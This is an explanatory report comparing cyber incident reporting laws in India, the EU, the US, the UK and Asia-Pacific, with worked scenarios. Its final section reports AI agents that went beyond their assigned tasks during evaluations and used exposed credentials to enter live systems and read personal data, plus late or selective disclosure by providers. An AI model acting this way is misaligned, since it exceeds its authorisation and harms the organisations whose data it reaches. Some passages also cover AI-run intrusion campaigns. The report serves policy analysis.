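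Starting the six-hour clock at 23:40 would put the deadline at 05:40, before anyone had seen the alert. That seems too strict, since monitoring software flags many harmless logins. However, a firm that left alerts unread for a week would struggle to argue that it had noticed nothing. Starting at 09:15 is more defensible because the clerk might have been on holiday. But the rule also covers suspected incidents, so it is safest to start at 08:00 and report by 14:00 unless the clerk has explained the login by then.

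The FAQs cast doubt on whether the six-hour limit applies to this login. The priority list in the 2013 Rules has a separate category for compromised individual user accounts, and CERT-In left that category out of its four criteria. The pharmacy could therefore argue that it had a "reasonable time" to report. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because a short email within six hours would remove the risk.

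On Friday at 16:30, the pharmacy's analysts confirm from the logs that the intruder copied 40,000 customer records. A data breach qualifies under both the Directions and the FAQs, so the report is due by 22:30. Wednesday's report of the login may not satisfy this duty, because a data breach is a separate item on the list. The pharmacy should send the new facts and quote its existing tracking number.

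If a security researcher had instead emailed the pharmacy a genuine sample of the records at 10:00 that day, and staff had read it at once, the six hours would have started then. The deadline would have passed at 16:00, half an hour before the analysts finished checking.

| Event | Must the pharmacy report it? | When the six hours start |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scan of the public website | No | They don't |
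| Login with a valid password | Yes under the Directions; the FAQs leave the six-hour limit in doubt | Wednesday 08:00, on a cautious reading |
| Confirmed theft of records | Yes | Friday 16:30, or earlier if an outsider had already told the pharmacy |

### The supporting duties

CERT-In requires organisations to keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days. An organisation may need these logs to confirm a theft, and investigators need old ones because the first sign of trouble often appears long after the break-in. The FAQs also include records of failed events, which investigators need because a hundred failed logins followed by a successful one suggest that somebody guessed the password. Six months is too short for some cases. In 2018, the hotel company Marriott discovered intruders who had been in its Starwood reservation system since 2014.

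The Directions require organisations to keep these logs in India. In one FAQ answer, CERT-In allows storage abroad if the organisation can produce the logs within a reasonable time, but in the next it says that anyone serving Indian users must keep logs "in Indian jurisdiction". An article from Conventus Law also notes the conflict between the FAQs and the Directions. Organisations can avoid the problem by keeping a copy in India.

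Organisations must synchronise their system clocks with time servers run by two government bodies, the National Informatics Centre and the National Physical Laboratory, or with servers that trace their time to these. Investigators need this because they combine logs from many machines. If the firewall's clock is seven minutes ahead of the database server's, the theft can appear to come before the break-in. Khaitan & Co (2022) wrote that companies were "in disarray" over this and other requirements five weeks before the Directions took effect. CERT-In then explained that companies could use other accurate time sources that agree with the official ones, and didn't have to set their systems to Indian time.

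Each organisation must also give CERT-In the name, mobile number and email address of a contact. CERT-In sometimes learns of an attack before the victim does, for example when it finds stolen passwords on a criminal's server. A warning sent to a general enquiries address on a Saturday might go unread until Monday.

The most contested duty requires data centres, cloud companies, firms that rent out virtual servers, and VPN services to keep records on their customers. It covers VPNs that members of the public buy to hide their internet address from the websites they visit, but the FAQs exempt a company's own VPN for its staff. Providers must record each customer's verified name, address and contact numbers, the internet addresses the customer used, the dates and purpose of hire, and who owns the customer if it is a business. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer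 leaves. Cryptocurrency exchanges and wallet providers must keep identity and transaction records for five years.

Attackers often rent servers or use VPNs so that victims see the provider's internet address instead of the attacker's. An investigator can use the provider's customer records to trace that address to a person. This works less well against criminals who sign up with stolen identity documents or choose a provider that ignores Indian law.

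### The objections of 2022

Linklaters called the six-hour limit "very onerous" and predicted that companies would often miss it. In May 2022, eleven international industry associations asked CERT-In to extend the limit to 72 hours, arguing mainly that companies need the first hours to contain an attack and find out what has happened. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, replied that India was being generous because some countries demanded immediate reports.

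The FAQs largely answered this objection, since a company can make a partial report in a few minutes. Deciding whether an alert is reportable is harder, and a company may have to do it at night without a lawyer. The case for fast reporting has grown stronger since 2022. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the Zero Energy range took less than six hours, so an attack at that pace could finish before the first report was due. CERT-In can warn other likely targets only after it hears from the first victim.

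Critics had a better case when they called the list of reportable incidents too broad. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *Cyber Security* (2022) described it as significantly wider than the earlier list. It includes phishing without any threshold, although a large company may receive thousands of phishing emails a day. An article from Conventus Law proposed a minimum impact below which companies would not have to report, much as India's rules for social media use a threshold of five million users. CERT-In's four criteria serve a similar purpose, but they appear in a document with no legal force, and CERT-In never amended the Directions to match.

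The privacy objections were mainly about customer records. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued that keeping the records for five years was excessive, that CERT-In had not defined terms such as "VPN service providers", and that India had no data protection law to prevent misuse. Conventus Law's article warned that storing more personal data could lead to more privacy violations. Records identifying VPN customers would also be valuable to thieves.

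In June 2022 ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN announced they would remove their physical servers from India rather than keep such records. ExpressVPN kept offering customers Indian internet addresses through servers in Singapore and Britain. Chandrasekhar had already said that VPN companies unwilling to follow the rules would have to leave. CERT-In argued in the FAQs that the Directions did not affect the right to privacy, because it would request information case by case after an incident rather than collect it continuously.

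That addresses the fear of constant surveillance but not the objection to retention, because the provider must keep the records even if CERT-In never asks for them. The departures also weakened the case for the rule, because investigators gained no records from these companies and lost the chance to examine servers in India, while the customers could still hide their addresses.

The Foundation says there was no public consultation on the Directions, while CERT-In says it consulted stakeholders in March 2022. Both can be true if CERT-In consulted selected companies and government bodies without publishing a draft.

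CERT-In's clearest concession was extra time. Its *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) postponed all the Directions for MSMEs until 25 September 2022, after which they had the same six-hour deadline as banks. It also gave data centres, cloud companies, virtual server firms and VPN services until that date to start verifying customers' names and contact details. CERT-In signed the order on 27 June, the day the Directions took effect, so MSMEs had already had to prepare for a June start. MeitY's *CERT-In extends timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) explained that MSMEs needed time to build capacity. The Foundation doubted that three months would help a firm that could not store or protect so much data.

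### The rule in 2026

No published amendment appears to have changed the six-hour deadline since then, and CERT-In's website still lists the Directions. Parliament has, however, raised the maximum fine for disobeying the agency. CERT-In's AI security audit guidelines from November repeat the deadline, as the Blueprint does. They also call for 180 days of logs, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026).

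Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that CERT-In did not state the guidelines' legal basis, when they apply or what happens to those who ignore them, and that the guidelines don't relax standards for small firms' high-risk and critical AI systems. As with the Blueprint, only the 2022 Directions make six-hour reporting compulsory. If an AI system fails without any attack, leak or suspicious activity, the Directions probably don't apply, and a six-hour report would be voluntary.

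Non-bank payment operators must now also notify the Reserve Bank within six hours, according to Business Standard's *RBI's 6-hour reporting rule could help curb cyber threats, frauds* (2026).

### Beside the data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 adds a separate duty to give notice of personal data breaches. This duty is due to take effect in May 2027, eighteen months after the government published the detailed rules in November 2025. The Act is meant to protect the people whose data the company held, whereas CERT-In aims to stop the attack and warn others.

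| | CERT-In's Directions | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | A listed cyber incident, with or without personal data | Any personal data breach, however small |
| Who must hear of it | CERT-In | The Data Protection Board and every affected person |
| Time allowed | Six hours | Without delay, then a detailed report to the Board within 72 hours unless it allows longer |
| Contents | Whatever the organisation knows so far | For the Board, the causes, remedies and any findings about who was responsible; for affected people, the likely consequences and how to protect themselves |
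| Minimum period for keeping logs | 180 days | One year |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | 10 million rupees | 2 billion rupees |

Neither notice replaces the other. If the pharmacy's theft happened after May 2027, the pharmacy would have to tell CERT-In by 22:30 on Friday, alert the Board and 40,000 customers without delay, and send the Board a fuller account by 16:30 on Monday. If an intruder defaced its home page without touching personal data, it would have reason to contact only CERT-In. If an employee accidentally deleted the only copy of some customers' records, the pharmacy would have to notify the Board and those customers, but probably not CERT-In, whose list of reportable incidents doesn't include accidental deletion.

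The Act also fills part of the gap that the Internet Freedom Foundation criticised in 2022. VPN and cloud companies will have to protect their customer records with reasonable safeguards or risk a large penalty. But they will not be able to delete the records any sooner, because the Act's duty to erase unneeded data does not cover data that another law requires a company to keep.

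## How do reporting rules differ across countries?

India gives almost every organisation six hours to report an incident. China and Singapore set shorter limits for critical infrastructure, but neither applies a limit as short as India's to so many small businesses. The EU lets organisations send a brief warning within one day and a fuller report within three days. The United States and the United Kingdom have each spent years working on a broader reporting law, but neither law was in force in early December 2026.

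| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National CSIRT or regulator | Maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" organisations, €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones |
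| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Product flaw that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | National CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| US: securities rules | Listed companies | Incident that matters to investors ("material") | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through a regulatory filing | Action by the Securities and Exchange Commission |
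| US: CIRCIA (rule not final) | Covered critical infrastructure organisations | Substantial incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | Subpoena, then court action |
| UK: 2018 Regulations | Essential services and some digital services | Significant disruption of the service | 72 hours | Sector regulator | Up to £17 million |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | The same, plus data centres, managed service providers and others | Significant impact, including likely impact | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Regulator and NCSC together | As introduced, up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
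| Australia: critical infrastructure | Those responsible for listed assets | Incident affecting the asset | 12 hours if it significantly affects an essential service, otherwise 72 hours | ASD | 250 penalty units for a company, over A$80,000 |
| Australia: ransom payments | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and critical infrastructure | Payment to an extortionist | 72 hours after payment | ASD, for the government | 300 penalty units for a company, roughly A$100,000 |
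| Singapore | Owners of designated critical systems | Listed incidents, such as unauthorised access | 2 hours, with details later | Commissioner of Cybersecurity | Up to two years in prison, a fine of up to S$100,000, or both |
| China | Network operators | Incident rated "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector authority and police, or provincial internet regulator | Fines, up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
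| Japan | Designated infrastructure operators | Intrusion into an important system, or an event that could lead to one | Set by ministerial order | Sector minister and prime minister | Up to 2 million yen for defying a correction order |
| South Korea | Telecom and online service providers | Intrusion | 24 hours | Science ministry or its internet security agency | Administrative fine, up to 30 million won when the deadline took effect in 2024 |
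| New Zealand | No general duty | n/a | n/a | NCSC takes voluntary reports | None |

Reporting deadlines start from different events. In Singapore and South Korea, they start when the organization learns of the incident. An American listed company has four business days from when it decides the incident is material. It must decide "without unreasonable delay" but might not do so until a week after the break-in. Deadlines for reporting ransom payments start from the payment. A report under a 72-hour rule can therefore come much more than a day before one under a four-day rule.

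### Europe's staged reports

Under the NIS2 Directive, an organisation only has to state in its first message whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact and any available *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as a hostile internet address or a malicious file that other defenders can search for. The final report explains the probable cause and the remedies.

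The organisation's national CSIRT should respond within 24 hours of the warning where possible, and advise on containing the attack if asked. This help is a practical reason to report early, even when a firm doubts that the incident is serious enough to require a report.

The meaning of "significant" is less certain. The European Commission has set figures for cloud companies, managed service providers and some other digital businesses, which must report any incident that causes a financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower. Hospitals and water companies must apply the directive's general wording and any thresholds their own country has added. Since national laws differ, a company with plants in four member states may have to report an incident in one but not in another.

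Banks follow a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report a flaw in their own product once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround exists. The final report on a severe incident, such as an intruder tampering with the company's update server, is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

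The Act does not require companies to report flaws that nobody has exploited. Mozilla would have had to report any one of the 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox only if it learned of an attack that exploited that flaw. China, by contrast, has since 2021 required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, whether or not anyone has exploited them.

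Dozens of security specialists objected to an early draft of the European rule in 2023. They feared that governments would collect details of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the governments could use themselves. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but let a CSIRT delay passing a report to its counterparts when sharing it would be dangerous. The objection is more serious now that AI models can turn a short description of a flaw into a working attack. But manufacturers' customers cannot protect themselves against attacks they don't know about, and the first warning need not include enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

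One attack in Europe can trigger several of these duties. If it exposes personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a report to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal, run by ENISA, where an organisation could submit one report for every authority entitled to it. The same package would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require these reports only for high-risk breaches.

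The portal would open at the earliest 18 months after the proposal becomes law, and until then firms have to file separately. It would save teams from entering the same details more than once during an emergency. Firms would still have to check whether an incident is reportable under each law, because each would keep its own trigger.

### The unfinished American rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 and left CISA to decide who must report what. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. It then scheduled public meetings for March and April (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). A funding lapse at its parent department forced CISA to postpone them (PwC, *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, 2026), and it held them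 in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

The final CIRCIA rule reached the White House for review on 1 October. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, which encourages everyone else to report voluntarily.

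The main dispute is over how many organisations and incidents the rule should cover. CISA's draft would reach an estimated 316,244 entities in 16 sectors. According to Mondaq, companies complained that its definition of a reportable incident would flood the agency with minor cases and that victims would have to hand over sensitive information. The first complaint has some merit, because CISA expected about 210,000 reports by 2033, and a report that nobody reads takes up the victim's time without warning anyone. But companies also benefit from a narrow definition, because it lets them keep more incidents private.

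They have a stronger case on duplication. A government review in 2023 counted 45 federal reporting requirements administered by 22 agencies. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an energy company may have to report one incident to several of them, each with its own deadline and definition. Banks have 36 hours to report a serious incident to their federal regulator, while defence contractors have 72 hours to report to the Pentagon. Under CIRCIA, a report to another agency can count as a report to CISA if it contains substantially similar information, arrives within a similar time and is covered by an agreement between that agency and CISA to share it. In September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize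 incident reporting* (2026), but how closely it fits them won't be clear until the text is published.

CIRCIA's penalties are mild. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it first requests information and can then issue a subpoena. If the company still refuses, the Justice Department can take it to court. Congress set no fine for reporting late.

The securities rule is already in force, but it is designed to inform investors. A listed company must publish the nature, scope and timing of a material incident and its likely effect on the business. It may omit technical details if publishing them would hinder its response, though other defenders often need those details. The rule does not apply to unlisted companies, which include many hospitals and water utilities.

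### Britain's Bill

Under Britain's 2018 Regulations, an operator does not have to report an attacker who has broken in until the attacker disrupts the service. The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who could lock a company out of its own network at any time. The operator also reports only to its regulator, which then tells the NCSC, and this extra step delays help.

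The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close both gaps. Operators would have to report attacks likely to have a significant impact, even if the attacks had not yet caused disruption. Their 24-hour notification would need only a name, the affected service and brief details, and would go to the NCSC and the regulator at the same time. The 72-hour report would cover the nature and effects of the incident as far as the operator knows them. David McIlwaine of the law firm Pinsent Masons observed that it still "will require immediate action and investigation".

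Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to notify any customers probably harmed by an incident. The Kaseya attack, which spread through such providers, shows why this duty is needed. One practical difficulty, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), is that genuine warnings often tell people to change a password or check their account, just as phishing messages do. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software, 46% of British adults had doubted whether a message was genuine. Providers could reduce the problem by agreeing with customers in advance where they will post such warnings.

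Parliament had not finished considering the Bill by early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to return to the Bill on 7 December. Martin (2026) writes in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the Bill has been in development for more than five years, and that a Lords committee thinks it still falls short of the security standards Britain needs.

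The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists incident reporting among the measures that need secondary legislation, so the new deadlines will not start at Royal Assent. Ministers will write that legislation after a consultation, and it will also define a "significant" impact. Until it takes effect, a British power company will still have 72 hours to report an incident and will not have to report an intruder who has not yet disrupted its service.

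### Asia and the Pacific

In Australia, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on its effect. If an attack significantly affects the availability of an essential service, the responsible company must tell ASD within 12 hours. If it affects the system in another way, such as by exposing confidential data, the company has 72 hours. The company can first report by phone but must follow up with a written record.

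The separate duty to report ransom payments began in May 2025. It covers many companies outside critical infrastructure, although the turnover threshold exempts most small businesses, and it applies even if an insurer or negotiator pays for the victim. The government wanted the rule because ransom victims seldom come forward, so officials had to guess how much criminals were collecting. A victim that refuses to pay does not have to report under this rule, so the figures measure successful extortion better than attempts.

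Singapore can require a report within two hours partly because the rule covers so few organisations, and the owner of each designated system already knows about the duty and whom to call. Other companies may still have to report under different laws. Singapore's central bank gives financial firms one hour to report a serious incident, and the data protection law gives any organisation three days to report a personal data breach once it has judged the breach notifiable.

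China's rules, in force since 1 November 2025, are the strictest on paper. Critical infrastructure operators have one hour to report an incident, central government bodies have two and most other network operators have four. The duty begins at the "relatively major" level, which includes a leak of data on a million people or direct losses of five million yuan. A company can seldom count stolen records within an hour, so it has to guess the level. It has a reason to guess high, because a company that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly can get a lighter penalty or none, while one that concealed an incident faces a heavier one.

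Japan long relied mainly on sector rules and voluntary cooperation. Its Active Cyber Defence legislation, passed in May 2025, requires operators in 15 infrastructure sectors to report intrusions to the government. That duty had to take effect by November 2026. The Act leaves the timing of reports to ministerial orders. An operator that fails to report is first ordered to correct the failure, and commits an offence only if it disobeys. All businesses must also report serious personal data breaches to Japan's privacy regulator, usually within three to five days.

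South Korea's 24-hour rule covers telecom and internet companies. They must report further facts within 24 hours of establishing them, rather than by a fixed second deadline. After a series of large breaches in 2025, the government said it would increase the penalties for late reporting.

New Zealand does not generally require victims to report cyberattacks to the NCSC. Banks and insurers must report material attacks to the central bank within 72 hours, and any organisation must tell the Privacy Commissioner about a privacy breach likely to cause serious harm. A ransomware attack that stops a factory but doesn't affect personal data may therefore never be officially recorded.

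The same is true of large parts of the British and American economies. In July 2025 Archie Norman, chairman of the retailer Marks & Spencer, told MPs he had reason to believe that two big British companies had suffered serious attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. Retail chains fall outside both the 2018 Regulations and the sectors named in the Bill. Victims who report voluntarily are probably more candid than those who report under threat of a fine, but an agency cannot use the reports it receives to estimate how many attacks go unreported.

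### Speed, detail and thresholds

A short reporting deadline gets an agency involved sooner but gives it less information to pass on to other potential victims. The agency can offer help as soon as it learns that there is an intruder. To warn others, it needs to know the flaw the intruder used, an address the attack came from or the method of attack, and investigators may take days to find those.

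Reporting an incident takes people away from responding to it. At a large bank, lawyers and compliance staff can write the report while engineers disconnect machines. At a small clinic, one person may have to do both, which is a reason to keep the initial report form to a few lines.

Staged reporting is meant to get both an early warning and a reliable account from the same victim. It means more paperwork, and firms may treat the later reports as a formality once their systems are running again. Europe's version also has a gap, because indicators of compromise are due only at 72 hours, though a firm may have found a hostile address in the first hour. India asks victims to immediately send whatever technical details they have readily available, which suits fast attacks better.

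At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical pace on the Zero Energy range, an intrusion takes less than a day. If an attacker ran that model against ten companies simultaneously, and one of them noticed at once but reported 24 hours later, the attacks on the other nine would probably be over by then. A report after six hours might help some of them, if the agency could quickly turn it into a usable warning. A deadline measured in hours gives little protection against an attacker who can choose all the targets on the same day. Reporting is more useful against campaigns that move from victim to victim over weeks, and for learning afterwards which defences failed.

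The reporting threshold determines which incidents an agency hears about. In February 2024, American agencies disclosed that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. Nothing had stopped working for most of that time, so a rule that applies only after a disruption, as Britain's does now, would not have required a report.

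Near misses are harder to define. The British Bill would count events "capable of" having an adverse effect, which could include almost any phishing email. An amendment in a paper published by the UK Parliament would narrow this to events "likely" to have one. In the same paper, Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, proposes deleting the words "could have had" from the definition of a data centre incident. Data centres would then not have to report attacks that their defences stopped.

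Near misses also show which defences work. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hundred networks and network segmentation stops it in eighty. An agency that hears only about the other twenty might conclude that segmentation is useless. NIS2 addresses this by making near-miss reports voluntary, so firms with time to spare can send them, but no firm has to work out whether the law requires it to report each blocked email. Agencies could get better evidence by asking a small sample of organisations to report blocked intrusions for a month each year. That would cost much less than making everyone report them and would avoid relying on volunteers.

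### One intrusion, five jurisdictions

Suppose an American hospital group, listed in New York, has hospitals in Germany, India, Australia, Singapore and the United States, and monitors its network from Munich. At 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 (all times are German), an analyst sees an administrator's account connecting to hundreds of servers within seconds. The shared patient record system has stopped responding at every hospital. Assume that each country's critical infrastructure law covers the hospitals there, and that the group recognises at once how serious the incident is.

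- **Monday 11:00, Singapore.** The group knows which system has failed and that somebody is misusing an administrator's account. It can give a contact and describe the effect on patients, but probably not how the intruder got in.
- **Monday 15:00, India.** Staff have disabled the account and listed most of the servers it reached. They may have one or two internet addresses that the intruder used.
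- **Monday 21:00, Australia.** The 12-hour limit applies because hospitals have lost an essential system. The group knows which wards have switched to paper and may have found the way in, such as an unpatched VPN server.
- **Tuesday 09:00, Germany.** The early warning under NIS2 asks for less than the group has already told India.
- **Thursday 09:00, Germany.** The group has had three days to assess the damage and collect indicators of compromise. It owes the NIS2 notification and a GDPR report, since losing access to patient records is itself a breach of personal data.
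- **Tuesday 15 December, United States.** If the group decided on Wednesday 9 December that the incident was material, its public filing is due by this date. It should be able to describe the disruption and give investors a first idea of the cost.
- **About 10 January 2027, Germany.** The final report is due a month after Thursday's notification. By then investigators have probably established the cause, unless the intruder erased the logs.

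The group does not have to report to CISA. If the CIRCIA rule were in force and covered these hospitals, a report to CISA would also be due on Thursday at 09:00. American health privacy law allows much more time. If investigators confirm on 9 December that the intruder copied the records of 500 or more American patients, the group must notify the health department and the patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 7 February 2027, 60 days after that confirmation.

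Paying a ransom would start another deadline. If someone paid on behalf of the Australian hospitals at noon on Friday 11 December, the report to ASD would be due at noon on Monday. CIRCIA, once in force, would require a report by noon on Saturday.

The first three deadlines fall within twelve hours, and time zones make them harder to meet. In local time, Singapore's expires at 18:00, India's at 19:30 and Australia's at 07:00 on Tuesday in Sydney. If only the Australian lawyer may approve a report to ASD, the group has to wake that person during the night. It would do better to authorise the Munich team in advance, and to fill in every form from one dated record of confirmed facts. Without that record, five agencies may receive slightly different accounts, which the group would have to explain to a later investigator.

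The order of the deadlines would change if the analyst had caught the intruder before the record system failed. Australia's deadline would move from Monday night to Thursday morning, assuming the intruder had affected the system in some lesser way. Germany's would depend on whether the intrusion could have caused severe disruption. Singapore's and India's would not change, because unauthorised access is enough to trigger both.

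### Does any form ask whether the attacker used AI?

None of the laws in the table appears to require a victim to state whether the attacker used AI. Their reporting requirements cover the cause, the method or the suspected attacker in general terms, so a victim can mention AI there. India's form has no field for AI use.

CISA updated its incident reporting form on 9 November 2026, well after the warnings about frontier AI. Victims now report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and describe what they saw using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Mascellino reports no new question about AI. The catalogue has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, but it covers preparation outside the victim's network, which the victim cannot see.

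In February 2026 a committee of British MPs considered amendments, tabled by the MP Iqbal Mohamed, that would have required incident reports to describe any machine learning system involved and its role. The NCSC would have had 72 hours to pass technical information about such incidents to AISI. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, opposed the amendments, saying that the Bill is "technology-agnostic" and that singling out one source of risk would give it undue priority. The amendments were withdrawn.

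According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, reports under the Bill would measure an incident's impact but miss failure patterns specific to machine learning, and AISI would receive no incident data. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that parliamentarians complained in July that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it".

The government then moved closer to the critics' position. On 12 October it announced that it would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that secondary legislation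 and a consultation with industry will follow. Britain may therefore become one of the first countries to ask the question on its reporting forms, but not until ministers have written those rules.

A form can include a question about AI without treating it as the most important risk, just as many forms include one about ransomware, which weakens Narayan's objection. A better objection is that victims often cannot answer the question. In the hospital example, the speed of the connections on Monday morning suggests automation, but an ordinary script can also open hundreds of connections. By Thursday investigators might find stronger evidence of AI, such as a tool that rewrote its own code after each failure. Proof would usually have to come from the attacker's computer or the model provider's records, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no such records.

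In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it concluded was run by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Anthropic discovered this from activity on its own service. A victim that looked only at its own network would have seen stolen passwords and copied files, and might have reported an ordinary break-in.

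A compulsory yes-or-no question would therefore produce many guesses. The answers would also soon mean little, because "yes" would cover both an attacker who used a chatbot to correct a phishing email and one who left an AI agent to run the whole intrusion. With a more useful form, victims would describe what they saw that suggested AI, which steps of the attack it affected and how sure they are. They could answer "unknown", and would answer again in the final report, when investigators have had time to look.

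Unless governments ask about AI use in incident reports, they have to rely on model providers and security companies for evidence about AI-driven attacks. Model providers see only their own services, and security companies see only their own customers and have products to sell. There is no official figure to compare with Rapid7's low estimate of AI use in attacks. Agencies also cannot check ASD's judgement that AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks, because they lack the data to compare how attackers got in with and without AI, how long the attacks took and what stopped them. If the same AI agent attacks a clinic in India and a port in Australia, the two reports may look unrelated, even though the shared method would be a reason to warn others.

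## Who must report when an AI company's own model enters someone else's systems?

None of the main laws on AI developers clearly requires a company to tell the victim when its own model breaks into someone else's computers. India's six-hour rule may require the company to tell CERT-In, though CERT-In has not said so. On 15 October 2026, CERT-In issued advisory CIAD-2026-0049 and rated it critical. AI model providers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet.

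According to CERT-In's *Advisories* page, the AI agents went beyond what their assigned tasks authorised. They read business records, including personal data and confidential material, by using credentials and settings that organisations had left exposed. None of the affected organisations noticed the access, which the providers discovered in internal reviews and disclosed voluntarily. The advisory also covers a criminal campaign that used open-source AI agents.

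Any delay in telling the victims is dangerous because their credentials were exposed. CERT-In found that agents had worked out and used the same credential again in separate operations. A criminal could do the same until the owner changed it, and an owner who hadn't noticed the access would have no reason to change it.

The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) describes the advisory as India's first official account of such incidents and reports that CERT-In named neither the providers nor the victims. Deshmukh (2026), in *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*, translates an analysis by the Indian newspaper The Hindu, which notes that CERT-In also left out the dates, the industries and whether anyone had told the affected organisations. The Hindu found no statement by an AI company that mentioned Indian systems. An affected company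 could therefore have read the advisory without knowing it was a victim.

The confidentiality provisions in the 2013 Rules explain some of this secrecy, but they don't stop CERT-In from telling a victim privately. CERT-In could also have published the number of cases and the months they happened in without identifying anyone.

### What providers have disclosed elsewhere

Providers have said much more about similar incidents outside India.

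| Agents and victims | When the agents got in | When the provider found out | When the victim found out | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | July 2026 | Not known | Detected the attack itself | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one that Anthropic could not reach at first | 30 July, from Anthropic |
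| OpenAI's agents, Australian Medicare data portal | June | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September, from the prime minister |
| Unnamed providers' agents, Indian organisations | Not published | Not published | Not published | 15 October, from CERT-In |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face published its account.

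That admission prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own security tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had noticed. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

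Anthropic notified the organisations within four days of starting its review, which was fast compared with the other cases. But the review started only in July, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic's post doesn't mention reporting the incidents to any government.

OpenAI found the Australian cases in a review it carried out after the Hugging Face incident. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents got into a Medicare data portal containing private information, but not into anyone's medical records. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The other cases involved a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department and a national health statistics institute.

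Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had notified the government very late, and only by emailing a general inbox. OpenAI replied that it had wanted to investigate first so that it could give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A staged rule like Europe's would have let it send an early notice and give the full account later. OpenAI has since promised to fund cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

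The statistics institute's case shows another weakness of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI decided that the incident didn't meet its own criterion for disclosure, because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI may well be right, but the institute is better placed to judge because it knows which of its pages are meant to be public.

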